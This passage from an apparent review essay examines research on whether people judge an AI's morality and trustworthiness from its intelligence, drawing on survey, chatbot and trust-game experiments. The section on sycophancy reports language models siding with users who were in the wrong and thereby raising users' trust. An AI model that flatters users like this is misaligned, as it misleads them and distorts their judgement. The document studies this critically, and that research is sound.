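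The less intelligent AI may also help explain the danger ratings. Participants rated the very unintelligent OmegaAI in the main studies as more dangerous (about 4.4 to 4.7) than the ordinary one in Pilots C and D (about 4). Perhaps they worried that it would make mistakes. If so, an increase from very low intelligence to superintelligence would remove one danger and add another, leaving the rating much the same. An increase from ordinary intelligence would mostly add danger, as it did in Pilots C and D. Study 3 doesn't fit this explanation, because its participants expected danger to increase even though OmegaAI started out very unintelligent.

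Myers and Everett prefer a different explanation, in which intelligence makes an AI seem more able to do harm but also less inclined to, so the danger rating depends on which effect is stronger. Study 3 gives this some support. Participants who expected a larger increase in moral motivation also tended to expect the AI to be more trustworthy and less dangerous. Those who expected a larger increase in moral competence did not tend to expect less danger, and among people who expected the same increase in motivation, they tended to expect the AI to be slightly less trustworthy. However, these are correlations between answers to neighbouring questions, and general optimism about the breakthrough could have influenced several of the answers.

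Describing Tom as more intelligent never made him seem less dangerous. Myers and Everett write that it did in Study 1a, but in their supplement his average danger rating rose from 3.18 to 3.40, a change small enough to be due to chance. In the other four studies that included him, people thought Tom was more dangerous when he was described as more intelligent, although they also thought he was more moral.

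### Can a halo explain the results?

A simple halo effect would make people who admire an AI's intelligence think better of it in every respect. Myers and Everett argue, for several reasons, that such an effect cannot fully explain their results.

The paper reports that making an agent more moral raised its perceived intelligence more than making it more intelligent raised its perceived morality. In Study 1b, the estimated difference was −0.33 points, but this comes from a statistical model that also allows humans and AI to differ. In such a model, the main figure applies to one group, the reference group, and a second figure gives the difference between the groups.

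The averages in the supplement show that humans are the reference group. Becoming more intelligent raised Tom's morality rating by 0.23 points, while becoming more moral raised his intelligence rating by 0.55, and the difference matches the reported −0.33 apart from rounding. Adding the second estimate, 0.46, gives 0.13 for AI. The asymmetry therefore disappears for OmegaAI and, if anything, reverses. Becoming more intelligent raised its morality rating by 1.11 points, and becoming more moral raised its intelligence rating by 0.99. The human estimate has a standard error of 0.14, and the AI groups were about the same size, so a difference of 0.13 could easily be due to chance.

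Study 1a's results also suggest this. Intelligence changed OmegaAI's morality rating by 0.94 points, while morality changed its intelligence rating by 0.61 points. For Tom, morality clearly had the larger effect.

The pilots still provide some evidence of an asymmetry in judgements of AI, but it is mixed. In Pilot C, the two effects did not differ reliably on the general ratings, though morality had the larger effect when people compared OmegaAI with a human. In Pilot D, morality had a much larger effect on both measures. However, that study's story of OmegaAI's moral improvement began with it having struggled with "even basic questions" and ended with it far beyond its origins as a first attempt at an autonomous agent. Readers could reasonably conclude that it had become more intelligent as well as more ethical.

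Even a reliable asymmetry would be weak evidence against a halo effect, because a halo effect should lead people to infer competence from morality more strongly than morality from competence.

Myers and Everett also point out that the effects differed between humans and AI. A halo effect could produce that difference too, because a general impression has more influence where people know less. People have firm expectations about how moral an ordinary person is, whatever their intelligence, and much vaguer ones about an AI system they have never heard of.

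Their third argument is better. Describing an agent as more intelligent raised ratings of its moral competence more than ratings of its moral motivation, whereas a simple halo effect would raise both equally. Participants must therefore have distinguished between the two, probably reasoning that a more intelligent agent would be better at predicting and explaining things, including moral ones. But this reasoning explains only why ratings of moral competence rose more. A halo effect could still have raised the ratings of moral motivation, which matter most for merging.

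The ratings of danger are harder to attribute to a halo effect. A good general impression of an AI should make it seem safer, but in Pilots A, C and D people rated the more intelligent AI as both more moral and more dangerous. Something else also influenced their answers, most obviously the concern that a more intelligent AI could do more damage. A halo effect could still have been present but outweighed by this concern.

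Myers and Everett are right that a halo effect cannot explain everything they found, but they have not shown that it plays no part in judgements of an AI's motives. None of their nine studies asked about an irrelevant quality, such as how pleasant OmegaAI's voice would be. If describing OmegaAI as more intelligent had improved ratings of its voice as much as ratings of its moral motivation, a halo effect would be the likely cause of both.

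### From "very low" to "extremely high"

The main studies compare very high intelligence with very low intelligence. No group in Study 1a read about an OmegaAI of ordinary intelligence, so the difference between the two groups could have arisen because participants thought better of the highly intelligent AI, worse of the unintelligent one, or both. An agent with very little intelligence may not seem capable of having concerns at all. Participants who gave it a low score for moral motivation could have meant that it was too simple to care about anyone, rather than that it had bad values.

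In Pilot C, which best shows how people judge a familiar kind of AI when it improves, the morality rating rose by only a quarter of a point. Perceived intelligence also rose only modestly, from 4.92 to 5.87, because participants already thought the system fairly clever. Dividing the change in morality by the change in perceived intelligence gives a rough measure of how closely the two moved together. This ratio was 0.25 in Pilot C and 0.20 in Pilot D, and for OmegaAI it was 0.24 in Study 1a and 0.32 in Study 1b.

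These figures are similar enough to suggest that the main studies found larger effects mostly because they described larger differences in intelligence. (The division assumes that a step means the same thing anywhere on the scale, which may not be true.) If this explanation is right, people who consider a new model slightly cleverer than the last one would think only slightly better of its values. The effect could still add up over many releases if people kept revising their opinions upwards and nothing lowered them.

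In most of the studies, people who said they knew a lot about AI rated the AI's morality much as everyone else did. In Pilot C, however, they rated OmegaAI as less moral after the breakthrough than less knowledgeable participants did, whether the breakthrough had increased its intelligence or its morality. From Study 1b onwards, Myers and Everett also included a short quiz about where AI is used, but most participants in Study 2b answered every question correctly, so the quiz could not separate experts from novices there. Neither the self-ratings nor the quiz measured whether people knew how developers train AI systems to behave well.

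Myers and Everett note that they cannot say whether people outside Britain would respond the same way. They also changed intelligence and morality separately, so no participant learned that OmegaAI was dishonest and then that it had become brilliant. The findings apply to people who lack information about an AI's values, and who may revise their opinions much more easily than people with evidence of bad behaviour.

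All of this evidence also comes from questionnaires. Nobody used OmegaAI, relied on it or lost anything by trusting it. The single questions in the earlier studies are a limited measure of something as complicated as an opinion about character. Myers and Everett propose that future studies let people watch an AI play trust games, make moral decisions or give advice, because people might respond differently to intelligence they have seen than to an expert's report of it.

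OmegaAI also never expresses a moral view that participants could agree or disagree with, though they attributed concern for others to it. A person could believe that a superintelligent machine would care about fairness and still reject a real chatbot's advice that her brother should inherit the family house, because she thinks that would be unfair to her sister.

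## Judgements of systems that people know or talk to

Myers and Everett's participants had only read a few paragraphs about OmegaAI. People who use a real system also see what it does for them, how it words its answers and how often it fails. Some of this is evidence about what its makers built it to do, so it is harder to tell whether a good opinion of the system's values comes from its competence. Most researchers who study such systems have also asked about warmth, which is only partly about morality.

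### Assistants, recommenders and game players

*Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies with 3,300 people in the United States. Three of the studies, with 30 participants each, compared AI systems with ordinary tools that have similar uses. Participants thought the AI systems had more of a mind of their own, and were more inclined to thank them.

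In the next two studies, people wrote down their impressions of AI systems, and software counted the words about warmth and competence. Impressions of products such as Siri and Netflix's film recommendations contained slightly more about competence (10.7% of the content) than about warmth (9.4%). The gap was wider for AI in hiring, health care, education and facial recognition (11.5% and 8.5%). When people describe social groups, warmth usually comes first. If people judge a machine's ability first, a halo effect from competence is more likely, but word counts cannot show which judgement came first.

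In the sixth study, 154 people rated how "most Americans" saw 15 systems, using five-point scales. The warmth score was the average of the ratings for "warm" and "well-intentioned", and the competence score was the average for "competent" and "intelligent". Recommender systems scored 3.27 for competence and 2.70 for warmth. Programs that play games against people scored almost the same for competence as virtual assistants (3.65 and 3.68), but lower for warmth (2.66 and 3.11). So two kinds of system can have similar reputations for ability but different reputations for good intentions.

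Participants gave higher warmth scores to systems whose interests seemed to match people's, and higher competence scores to systems that seemed independent. The link between warmth and shared interests is less informative than it sounds, because the questionnaire item that best fits shared interests was a rating of how "good for society" a system was, and anyone who thinks a system is good for society will probably also call it well-intentioned.

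Two experiments with an invented system called Rho give better evidence. In the first, 901 people read about versions of Rho with different goals. Some versions were designed to find it "rewarding" to help people with their goals, such as winning a game, while others were rewarded for something else, such as beating them. The helpful versions scored only a little higher for shared interests (3.31 against 3.15), and McKee and colleagues estimate that this raised ratings of warmth by 0.09 points. In the second, 903 people read about a Rho that either acted on its own initiative or waited for a prompt. Ratings of independence differed more (3.42 against 2.80), which raised ratings of competence by an estimated 0.23 points. In their summary, McKee and colleagues refer to independence from human oversight, but an assistant that starts a task unprompted may still have someone watching it.

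In the ninth study, 1,040 people played two rounds of a game for money with a trained AI program. Each player received ten tokens per round and chose how many to give away. Each token given became five for the other player. If both gave everything, both ended the round with 50, and if neither gave anything, both kept 10. A player who gave nothing to a partner who gave everything ended with 60.

McKee and colleagues trained three programs that gave different weights to the other player's winnings. Participants rated the warmth of the program they were playing with before seeing what it had done, when they knew its goals only from a description. They rated the three programs 2.26, 2.80 and 3.08, from the least to the most aligned with their own interests. Goals explained about 9% of the variation in these warmth ratings, and 31% after two rounds of play. Participants also rated a program as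 more competent if it moved without waiting for them to press a button (3.68 versus 3.36), although the button did not affect how well it played.

People who rated their partner as warmer gave it more tokens in the first round, while competence ratings had no clear relationship with giving. But participants rated the program after choosing how much to give, so generous players may have rated it as warm to justify their gift.

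The paper's main text reports how goals affected perceived warmth and how independence affected perceived competence. It does not report whether the more independent program also seemed warmer, which would have been closer to a test of merging.

### Skill in a game of taking coins

A second set of experiments let participants watch their partners for longer. In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2024), 501 people played a video game called Coins with AI programs. Two players move around a small room and pick up coins in two colours, one for each player. In the standard version, a player gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two. With two coins of each colour, both players finish with two points if they take only their own colour, but with zero if each takes one of each.

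McKee and colleagues trained one program to raise only its own score and another to raise both players' scores. They also made a second version of each program by replacing, on average, half of its moves with random ones. As they expected, participants found the programs trained to raise both scores warmer than those trained to raise only their own, and the original programs more competent than the versions with random moves.

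In the first two studies, about 100 people each played twelve one-minute rounds with the four programs. They rated their partner after every round, and after every second round they said which of the last two partners they preferred. In the third study, 301 people played one round with a single program and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone.

Warmth predicted these preferences better than the points participants earned. In the first study, a statistical model using only participants' scores explained about 36% of the variation in preferences, while a model using ratings of warmth and competence explained 44%. In the second study, which changed the payoffs so that nobody could lose points, the figures were 21% and 50%. Ratings also predicted preferences better than scores did in the third study, where people had to act on their preference. In all three studies, people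 preferred warmer partners even when the analysis held participants' own scores constant.

In the first two studies, people tended to prefer the program they thought less competent, and in the third, perceived competence had no clear relationship with their choice. This may be because, under the rules of the game, a skilful selfish player takes more of the participant's coins than a clumsy one. Participants did prefer the clumsy selfish program to the steady one, and one wrote of feeling "anger and hatred" towards a selfish program. These results fit Landy and colleagues' argument that ability can make a bad character look worse.

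Another explanation from McKee and colleagues is that their instructions made the game sound like a contest, so participants took selfish play as a sign of skill. If so, participants rated a program as highly competent partly because they thought it was selfish.

Either way, participants had seen whether the program took their coins, so they had little need to guess its goals from its ability. Clumsiness, in the form of random moves, also made the considerate program take coins it would otherwise have left, and made the selfish program less efficient at taking coins. A player who saw only the result could mistake the considerate program's clumsiness for ill will and the selfish program's clumsiness for restraint.

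### Chatbots that perform badly on purpose

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied the quality of an AI system's answers, which neither of the papers above did. They instructed chatbots based on Gemini 2.0, Google's language model, to show one of three levels of warmth (minimal, medium or maximal) and one of the same three levels of competence, for nine combinations in all.

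The study's 115 participants came from the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles area, and their average age was 21. Of these, 58 talked to the chatbots that varied in warmth and competence. Each was given one topic (biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships) and had two exchanges with every version before rating it on seven-point scales. The table gives the average change in those ratings. Two of the changes were calculated by subtracting published figures: the change in perceived warmth when competence rose from medium to maximal, and the change in perceived competence when warmth rose from medium to maximal.

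| Change in the instructions | Perceived competence | Perceived warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Competence, minimal to medium | +2.47 | +1.12 |
| Competence, medium to maximal | +0.50 | −0.25 (not significant) |
| Warmth, minimal to medium | +0.44 | +1.75 |
| Warmth, medium to maximal | −0.04 (not significant) | +1.08 |

A minimally competent chatbot seemed much colder than a moderately competent one, but a highly competent chatbot seemed no warmer. Between minimal and medium competence, perceived warmth rose by 0.45 points for every point of perceived competence. At that rate, the step from medium to high competence would have added about 0.2 points. Instead, warmth fell by 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.14, so the study is unlikely to have missed a rise of that size.

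This differs from the results for OmegaAI, whose morality rating still rose a little when its ability went from ordinary to superintelligent. But Myers and Everett asked about morality, whereas Kadambi and colleagues asked how warm the chatbot was and gave "friendly" as an example. Participants may expect a superintelligent machine to have better principles but not to be friendlier.

Competence also affected ratings of warmth more than warmth affected ratings of competence, which is the opposite of what research on people would suggest. But that research was largely about morality, and the warmth rating here was about friendliness.

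Tone may account for some of the effect. The paper's appendix gives the general prompt, which defines competence as the perceived ability to achieve goals and associates it with intelligence, efficiency, skilfulness and confidence. The appendix does not give separate wording for each level. A language model told to show minimal competence may well write short, vague or dismissive replies, which would seem cold whatever readers thought of its ability. Nisbett and Wilson checked for a similar problem by showing their tapes without sound. Researchers could check for this one by asking other people to rate only the tone of the replies, or by keeping the friendly sentences identical and replacing correct facts with wrong ones.

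Even if the tone was the same throughout, a bad answer could make a chatbot seem cold, because someone who asks for help and gets none may feel brushed off. Moving from minimal to medium competence reduced participants' frustration by almost two points and raised their sense that the chatbot could take their perspective by about one point. When a chatbot misses the point of a question about a boyfriend, the user can't easily tell whether it is unable to understand or isn't trying. A good answer removes that doubt, leaving none for a better answer to remove, which would explain why the effect stopped at medium competence.

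A halo effect is also possible. Participants rated the medium-competence chatbot 0.71 points more similar to themselves than the minimal-competence one, and it's difficult to see how a better answer about biology would be evidence of similarity. This is roughly the kind of irrelevant rating that Myers and Everett's studies lacked. But competence did not reliably affect how human the chatbot seemed, so it did not improve every rating.

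The other 57 participants talked to chatbots that varied in two kinds of empathy. Instructions to share the user's feelings raised perceived warmth by 1.31 points between the lowest and highest levels, and did not significantly change perceived competence. Instructions to understand the user's point of view were meant to make the chatbot seem more understanding, but that rating rose by only 0.31 points, while perceived competence rose by 0.80 and perceived warmth by 0.32. So these participants, too, rated a chatbot as somewhat warmer when it seemed more capable, although the instructions to be understanding may also have made its replies kinder.

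The study had only 58 participants and asked a single question about warmth. Each participant met nine versions in succession, and contrasts between them may have exaggerated the differences. The study's most useful result is that competence had an uneven effect, which an experiment comparing only a very bad system with a very good one would miss.

### When the chatbot takes the user's side

People may also judge a chatbot's ability by whether they like what it tells them. Researchers call an AI system sycophantic when it flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how common this is in disputes between people. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members judge one another's conduct. The members had judged every poster to be in the wrong,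 but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how people respond. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read an AI's verdict that they were either right or wrong. In the second, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives to a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

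Afterwards, participants rated the AI from 0 to 7 on performance trust (for instance, whether it was capable and dependable) and moral trust (whether it was truthful and had integrity). In the live conversations, people whose chatbot took their side rated it 0.43 points higher on performance trust and 0.45 points higher on moral trust, increases of about 8% and 9%.

The chatbot in these conversations had only told people, none of whom had seen it do anything difficult, that they were right or wrong. Being told this changed their opinion of its ability about as much as their opinion of its character. They also became more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale.

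The comparison may overstate the effect of flattery. Neither experiment included a neutral AI, and in the live study the other chatbot was instructed to condemn the user, so some or all of the difference may come from people penalizing a critical AI. A third group, whose chatbot set out both sides of the quarrel without a verdict, would show how much of the difference came from agreement.

Style also mattered, at least in the imagined disputes. The paper gives a coefficient of 0.61 for the effect of agreement on moral trust but describes the difference between the groups as 6%. These figures can't both describe the same average difference, because 0.61 is 6% of about 10 and the scale stops at 7. Both could be correct if the coefficient applies only to replies in a machine-like style. The paper also reports that a friendlier style changed the effect by −0.63 points, which would leave almost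 no effect. On this reading, people placed more moral trust in an impersonal AI when it agreed with them, but agreement made little or no difference when the AI wrote like a close friend. The estimates are imprecise, and the live study did not vary style.

Participants did not seem to notice what had influenced them. They called the chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often when it agreed with everything they had done as when it condemned them. A longer version of the research, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), has three experiments and 2,405 participants.

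Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. They concluded that people like sycophantic AI but only partly notice its sycophancy, and that it may make their views more extreme and more confident. PsyPost's report on the study, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, refers to people's ratings of themselves, which are not evidence that flattery makes the chatbot look cleverer or more moral. The ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments are more relevant to that question.

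Agreement could raise both ratings of a chatbot without anyone inferring its values from its competence. Suppose a man believes he was right to miss his sister's wedding, and a chatbot agrees. He may conclude from its verdict that it has understood the case correctly and, separately, that it has decent values. This would not be merging, because the verdict is new information about the chatbot's values, even if he reads too much into it. Agreement may also have improved only one of the two judgements directly, and the other improved as a result. Cheng and colleagues' design cannot rule this out.

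If some users' chatbots agree with them and others' don't, agreement becomes one of the third factors that can make the two ratings correlate in a survey. The covariance it contributes is:

effect on competence × effect on morality × variance of agreement

In the live study, about half the participants had an agreeable chatbot. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0, its variance is 0.25, and the covariance is 0.43 × 0.45 × 0.25, or about 0.05. Dividing this by the standard deviations of the two ratings, which the paper's margins of error imply were roughly 1.4 and 1.7, gives a correlation of only about 0.02.

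Agreement of this strength could therefore explain very little of a sizeable correlation between the two ratings in a survey. To produce a correlation of 0.25 by itself, it would have to raise each rating by one standard deviation, more than three times as much as it did in the live study. Months of flattery might have a larger effect than eight rounds of conversation, and other things could also raise both ratings. The effect on the correlation depends on how much agreement varies from user to user. If a chatbot sided with everyone, each rating would rise equally for all users, and the two ratings would be no more correlated than before.

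## Trust in performance and trust in motives

Cheng and colleagues asked participants separately about performance trust and moral trust, but many researchers ask only how much people trust an AI system. If people trust a system more after it improves, they may think better of its motives, or they may just have noticed that it works. To tell which, researchers need questionnaires that measure the two kinds of trust separately and an account of how people come to trust machines.

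### How people come to trust a machine

Much of the early research was about people who supervised automatic equipment in factories, aircraft and the armed forces. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* describes two experiments in which operators supervised a simulated industrial process. Their trust in the automation depended mainly on how competent they thought it was. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that early theories similarly explained people's trust in a machine by how reliable, capable and predictable it seemed.

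Some people trust machines more readily than others, and people revise their trust in a particular machine as they see what it does. Everett and colleagues note that people quickly lose trust in an algorithm when they see it make mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy. For example, a user who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may stop trusting it to help with her taxes.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) argues that trust guides people's reliance on a machine when it is too complicated for them to understand fully. A pilot cannot inspect the software that flies her aircraft, so how closely she watches it depends partly on how much she trusts it. The paper defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An agent could fail to help because it is unable to or because it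 is working towards something else, so this definition allows for judgements of motive as well as ability.

### Three models of trust

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, proposed that people judge whether to trust someone by that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a specific domain. Benevolence is good intentions towards the person deciding whether to trust, and integrity is following principles that this person accepts. A good accountant knows tax law (ability), wants her client to do well (benevolence) and refuses to falsify a return (integrity).

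Ability is specific to a domain, so an accountant's skill with tax is no reason to let her perform surgery. Likewise, the programmer who asked a chatbot about her colleague's expenses had to assume that it was as good at handling such disputes as at coding, whatever its values were.

Lee and See adapted these ideas to machines, using the terms performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it does it, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. Malle and Ullman (2021), in *A multidimensional conception and measure of human-robot trust*, studied how ordinary people use words related to trust. They found four qualities, according to *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026). Reliable and capable belong to performance trust, and sincere and ethical belong to moral trust.

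The table shows roughly how the three models correspond.

| What the user wants to know | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | Malle and Ullman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it do the job, and do it every time? | Ability | Performance | Capable, reliable |
| Is it meant to serve my interests? | Benevolence | Purpose | Ethical |
| Does it go about things in an acceptable way? | Integrity | Process | Ethical, sincere |

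The models match least well on process and purpose. People can understand how a machine works without thinking it honest, and a machine can have a clear purpose that is bad. One questionnaire based on Lee and See's scheme measures purpose with statements such as "The system is programmed specifically to complete this task". A program written to steal passwords would score very well on this statement. Everett and colleagues point out that such statements do not measure good intentions.

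Sincerity is also hard to classify when the agent is a chatbot. Everett and colleagues think sincerity has become more important because ChatGPT has a reputation for "lying" when it makes false statements. Inventing a reference is a failure of performance, but a user who calls it a lie is making a moral judgement. If an update made the chatbot more accurate, that user might think it had become more honest.

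Ordinary definitions of trust also mix the two kinds. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), a study of how Africans understand trust, asked people what trust meant without specifying trust in AI. Their answers tended to combine words that suit machines with moral words such as honesty, tolerance and integrity. One respondent separated the two, defining trust as believing that a person is good and honest, or that a thing is "safe and reliable".

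*AI, Trust, and Teaming* gives military systems as a case where it matters to distinguish trust in performance from trust in motives. A weapon may be very good at finding targets, but this skill may be no evidence of its moral characteristics. The paper concludes that one should not rank two systems on a single scale of trustworthiness.

### Relying on a machine without approving of it

Lee and See call it misuse when people rely on a machine too much, and disuse when people reject one that would have helped them. Automation bias is a form of misuse in which people follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for information and weighing it themselves.

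In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people simulated flight tasks. Some participants had only the instruments, while others also had an automated aid that was usually right but sometimes failed. People with the aid made more errors of omission, such as missing an event because the aid had not pointed it out. They also made more errors of commission, which here meant following the aid's wrong recommendations although the instruments contradicted them.

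Participants could have made any of these errors without having a good opinion of the aid's values. A participant might have thought the aid more accurate than her own reading of the dials, or wanted to save effort. Everett and colleagues suggest that people also follow machines because they feel less accountable when they can assign responsibility to them. They cite a later study in which people felt less responsible for decisions in a simulated drone strike when AI assisted them. Someone with this motive might even follow a system she thought unscrupulous, as long as she expected it to be blamed.

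The flight task also gave participants no reason to think about the aid's values, since nothing suggested that it had any goal except a safe flight. Similarly, a driver who follows a navigation app down a flooded road has trusted its map too much. The app's values would matter to her only if she suspected, for instance, that it sent drivers past shops that paid for the traffic. An experiment on whether over-reliance includes moral trust would need a tool that could be accurate and still serve someone other than its user.

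### Two kinds of trust in one score

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a 12-item questionnaire that became known as the Trust in Automation Scale. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues describe it as commonly used, but say that nobody had comprehensively tested its statistical properties before they did. Its items include "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity", so a researcher who averages all the answers combines judgements of performance and character in one score.

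Suppose users of a translation program rate its reliability at 3 out of 7 and its integrity at 4, so that the average of only those two items is 3.5. The program's makers then fix a fault that made it crash, and users raise their reliability rating to 6 but leave integrity at 4. The average rises to 5. A researcher who saw only the average might conclude that better performance had improved users' opinion of the program's character, even though their integrity rating had not changed.

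Averaging can also hide a real change. If a security camera's reliability rating rises by 2 points because of new software, and its integrity rating falls by 2 because users discover that it records their conversations, the average stays the same.

Everett and colleagues list 12 questionnaires on trust in AI and automation. Six include items on both performance and morality, and four of these have separate subscales for different aspects of trust. The other two are Jian and colleagues' scale and a 40-item scale for robots, which asks what percentage of the time a robot will "function successfully" and "protect people". Without subscales, these two don't give separate scores for trust in performance and trust in morality. Neither does a single question about trust, such as the one Myers and Everett used.

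Separate scores avoid combining trust in performance and trust in motives into one number, but people may still interpret the same word differently. For example, "reliable" can describe a printer that rarely jams or a friend who keeps her promises. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a kind of companion may mean it in the second sense, but a researcher would count her answer as trust in performance.

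### When motives matter more than skill

The relative importance of performance and morality to people's trust in AI varies by system. In a 2026 preprint, *Trust in artificial intelligence is agent-specific and multidimensional*, Claessens and Everett examined trust in 20 AI systems. According to Everett and colleagues' summary, people's overall trust was positively related to both performance and morality, but performance was the stronger indicator for systems such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones.

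This makes sense, given what could go wrong. Most people who distrust a map worry about getting lost, but people who distrust an armed drone may believe that it can hit its target and still object to its choosing whom to kill. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people disapproved of autonomous weapons largely because they saw the weapons as less moral.

Trust in chatbots may fall somewhere between trust in maps and trust in drones. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) surveyed 115 students at British universities and found that perceived expertise and ethical risk were the strongest predictors of overall trust in ChatGPT. Frequent users trusted it more, while students who said they understood how language models work trusted it less.

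Surveys like these show how closely overall trust is related to judgements of a system's competence and of its values. They cannot show whether people merge the two judgements, because they don't test whether one affects the other. A person could give both great weight in deciding whether to trust a system without letting her opinion of its competence affect her opinion of its values.

Lalot and Bertram's study at the University of Basel comes closer to the question because it included chatbots that differed in a known way. Kern (2025), in *Conversing with chatbots*, reports that participants saw sample conversations between users and an invented chatbot, Conversea, then imagined talking to it. Competence and integrity mattered most for trust, while benevolence mattered less as long as the other two were present. Participants attributed these qualities to the chatbot itself, not only to the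 company behind it.

In some conversations, Conversea was personalised, for example by addressing the user by name and mentioning earlier conversations. Participants judged the personalised version especially competent and benevolent, but they did not think it had significantly more integrity or trust it significantly more overall. If people had a strong tendency to infer integrity from competence, both ratings should have risen. The result is only weak evidence against this tendency, because personalisation may have raised perceived competence too little for any effect on integrity to show. It may also have made some users uneasy about how much the chatbot remembered, which could have cancelled out a small gain.

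### A game of trust with an AI

In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) varied competence and warmth separately. They had 400 people in the United States play one round of a trust game for small sums of real money. Both players start with 10 tokens. The participant sends any number of them to the other player, the experimenter triples that number, and the other player decides how many to return. If the participant sends all 10, the other player has 40 and can return 20, leaving both with 20, or keep everything, leaving the participant with nothing.

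Before playing, participants read a short description of the other player, who was either a human or an AI agent. The description presented the player as either a partner who "wants what's best for you" or an opponent who wants what is best for themselves, and rated the player's skill in the game at either 1 or 10 out of 10.

Samson and Zaleskiewicz found that warmth had a larger effect when the other player was an AI than when it was human. Participants sent an average of 6.32 tokens to a well-disposed AI and 3.47 to a self-interested one, compared with 6.31 and 4.85 for humans. Describing the player as highly skilled raised the average from 4.89 tokens to 5.56, and this effect did not differ reliably between humans and AI. The researchers had expected warmth to matter more for humans and competence to matter more for AI.

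For each point of change in people's impressions, the description of the player's intentions also raised the number of tokens sent by more than the description of skill did. Averaged over human and AI players, the description of intentions raised perceived warmth by 1.90 points on a seven-point scale and the number of tokens sent by 2.15, or about 1.1 tokens per point. The description of skill raised perceived competence by 2.62 points and the number of tokens sent by 0.67, or about 0.26 tokens per point.

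Skill increased trust in this game, which is odd because returning tokens takes willingness rather than skill. Samson and Zaleskiewicz found no reliable sign that the effect of skill depended on the player's intentions, although one would expect skill to reduce what people sent to self-interested players, since a skilful opponent who cares only about winning should keep everything. Participants may have taken skill as a sign of fair dealing, which would be merging, or they may have treated "10/10" as a general recommendation without thinking about what a skilful player would do. Before the game, they rated how friendly, trustworthy and competent the other player seemed. Knowing whether the description of skill changed the first two ratings would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper does not report this.

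Samson and Zaleskiewicz suggest that people were less willing to trust the self-interested AI because they fear machines with goals of their own. Participants may instead have disliked giving money to a selfish machine. Everett and colleagues note that AI systems are unlikely to value money as humans do, which makes trust games played with them harder to interpret.

Good intentions mattered a great deal in this game but less in the Basel study. Participants had little reason to worry about Conversea's intentions because it gave no sign of wanting anything at its users' expense. In the trust game, the other player could gain by letting the participant down, and half the participants read that this player was self-interested. The difference fits Claessens and Everett's finding that what people base their trust on varies with the system.

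### How much trust comes through merging

A simple model with invented numbers shows how merging could contribute to trust in a chatbot:

trust = 0.5 × perceived performance + 0.4 × perceived morality + other influences

perceived morality = 0.3 × perceived performance + other influences

Suppose the chatbot improves, and perceived performance rises by 1 point. This adds 0.5 to trust directly. It also adds 0.3 to perceived morality, which adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to trust. Trust rises by 0.62 in total, and about a fifth of that comes through merging. The figure of 0.3 is plausible, since Myers and Everett's results for OmegaAI gave ratios of about that size.

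If people instead keep the two judgements completely separate, and performance has a direct weight of 0.62, a 1-point improvement in performance again raises trust by 0.62. A researcher who improved a chatbot and measured only trust could not tell these two cases apart.

Merging would also matter more for some systems than for others. The next table, again with invented numbers, keeps the effect of performance on perceived morality at 0.3 and changes the two weights.

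| System | Weight of performance | Weight of morality | Total effect of performance on trust | Part that comes through merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation app | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.03 (4%) |
| Chatbot | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.12 (19%) |
| Armed drone | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.21 (51%) |

Taking good performance as a sign of morality hardly affects trust in the navigation app, because people care little about the app's morality. For the drone, it accounts for half of the extra trust. But people may not connect performance with morality in the same way for every system. If a more accurate drone seemed less moral, so that the effect of performance on perceived morality was −0.3 instead of 0.3, the total effect on trust would be 0.2 − 0.21 = −0.01, and greater accuracy would barely change trust.

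An experiment that varies only performance is not enough to estimate all these numbers for a real system. By randomly assigning participants to see a better or worse version, a researcher can estimate the effect of better performance on trust (0.62) and on perceived morality (0.3). The weight of morality (0.4) is harder to estimate because something else, such as enthusiasm for technology, may raise both trust and ratings of morality. The researcher would then overestimate that weight, and therefore the share of trust that comes through merging. To avoid this, she would also need to vary what participants learn about the system's morality while keeping its performance the same.

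*Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, one varying a robot's skill and the other its intentions. In the first, 155 people watched a video of a robot guessing which of three shells hid an object. The skilful robot was right three times out of four and the unskilful one only once, slightly worse than chance. The robot gave very short answers, such as "left", so that its manner would not affect how warm it seemed. In the second, with 157 people, the robot's intentions were either compatible or incompatible with those of the human player. Skill raised trust in the first experiment and compatible intentions raised it in the second. A researcher could estimate all three numbers in the model by varying both skill and intentions in one experiment and asking every participant about the robot's skill, its motives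 and their overall trust.

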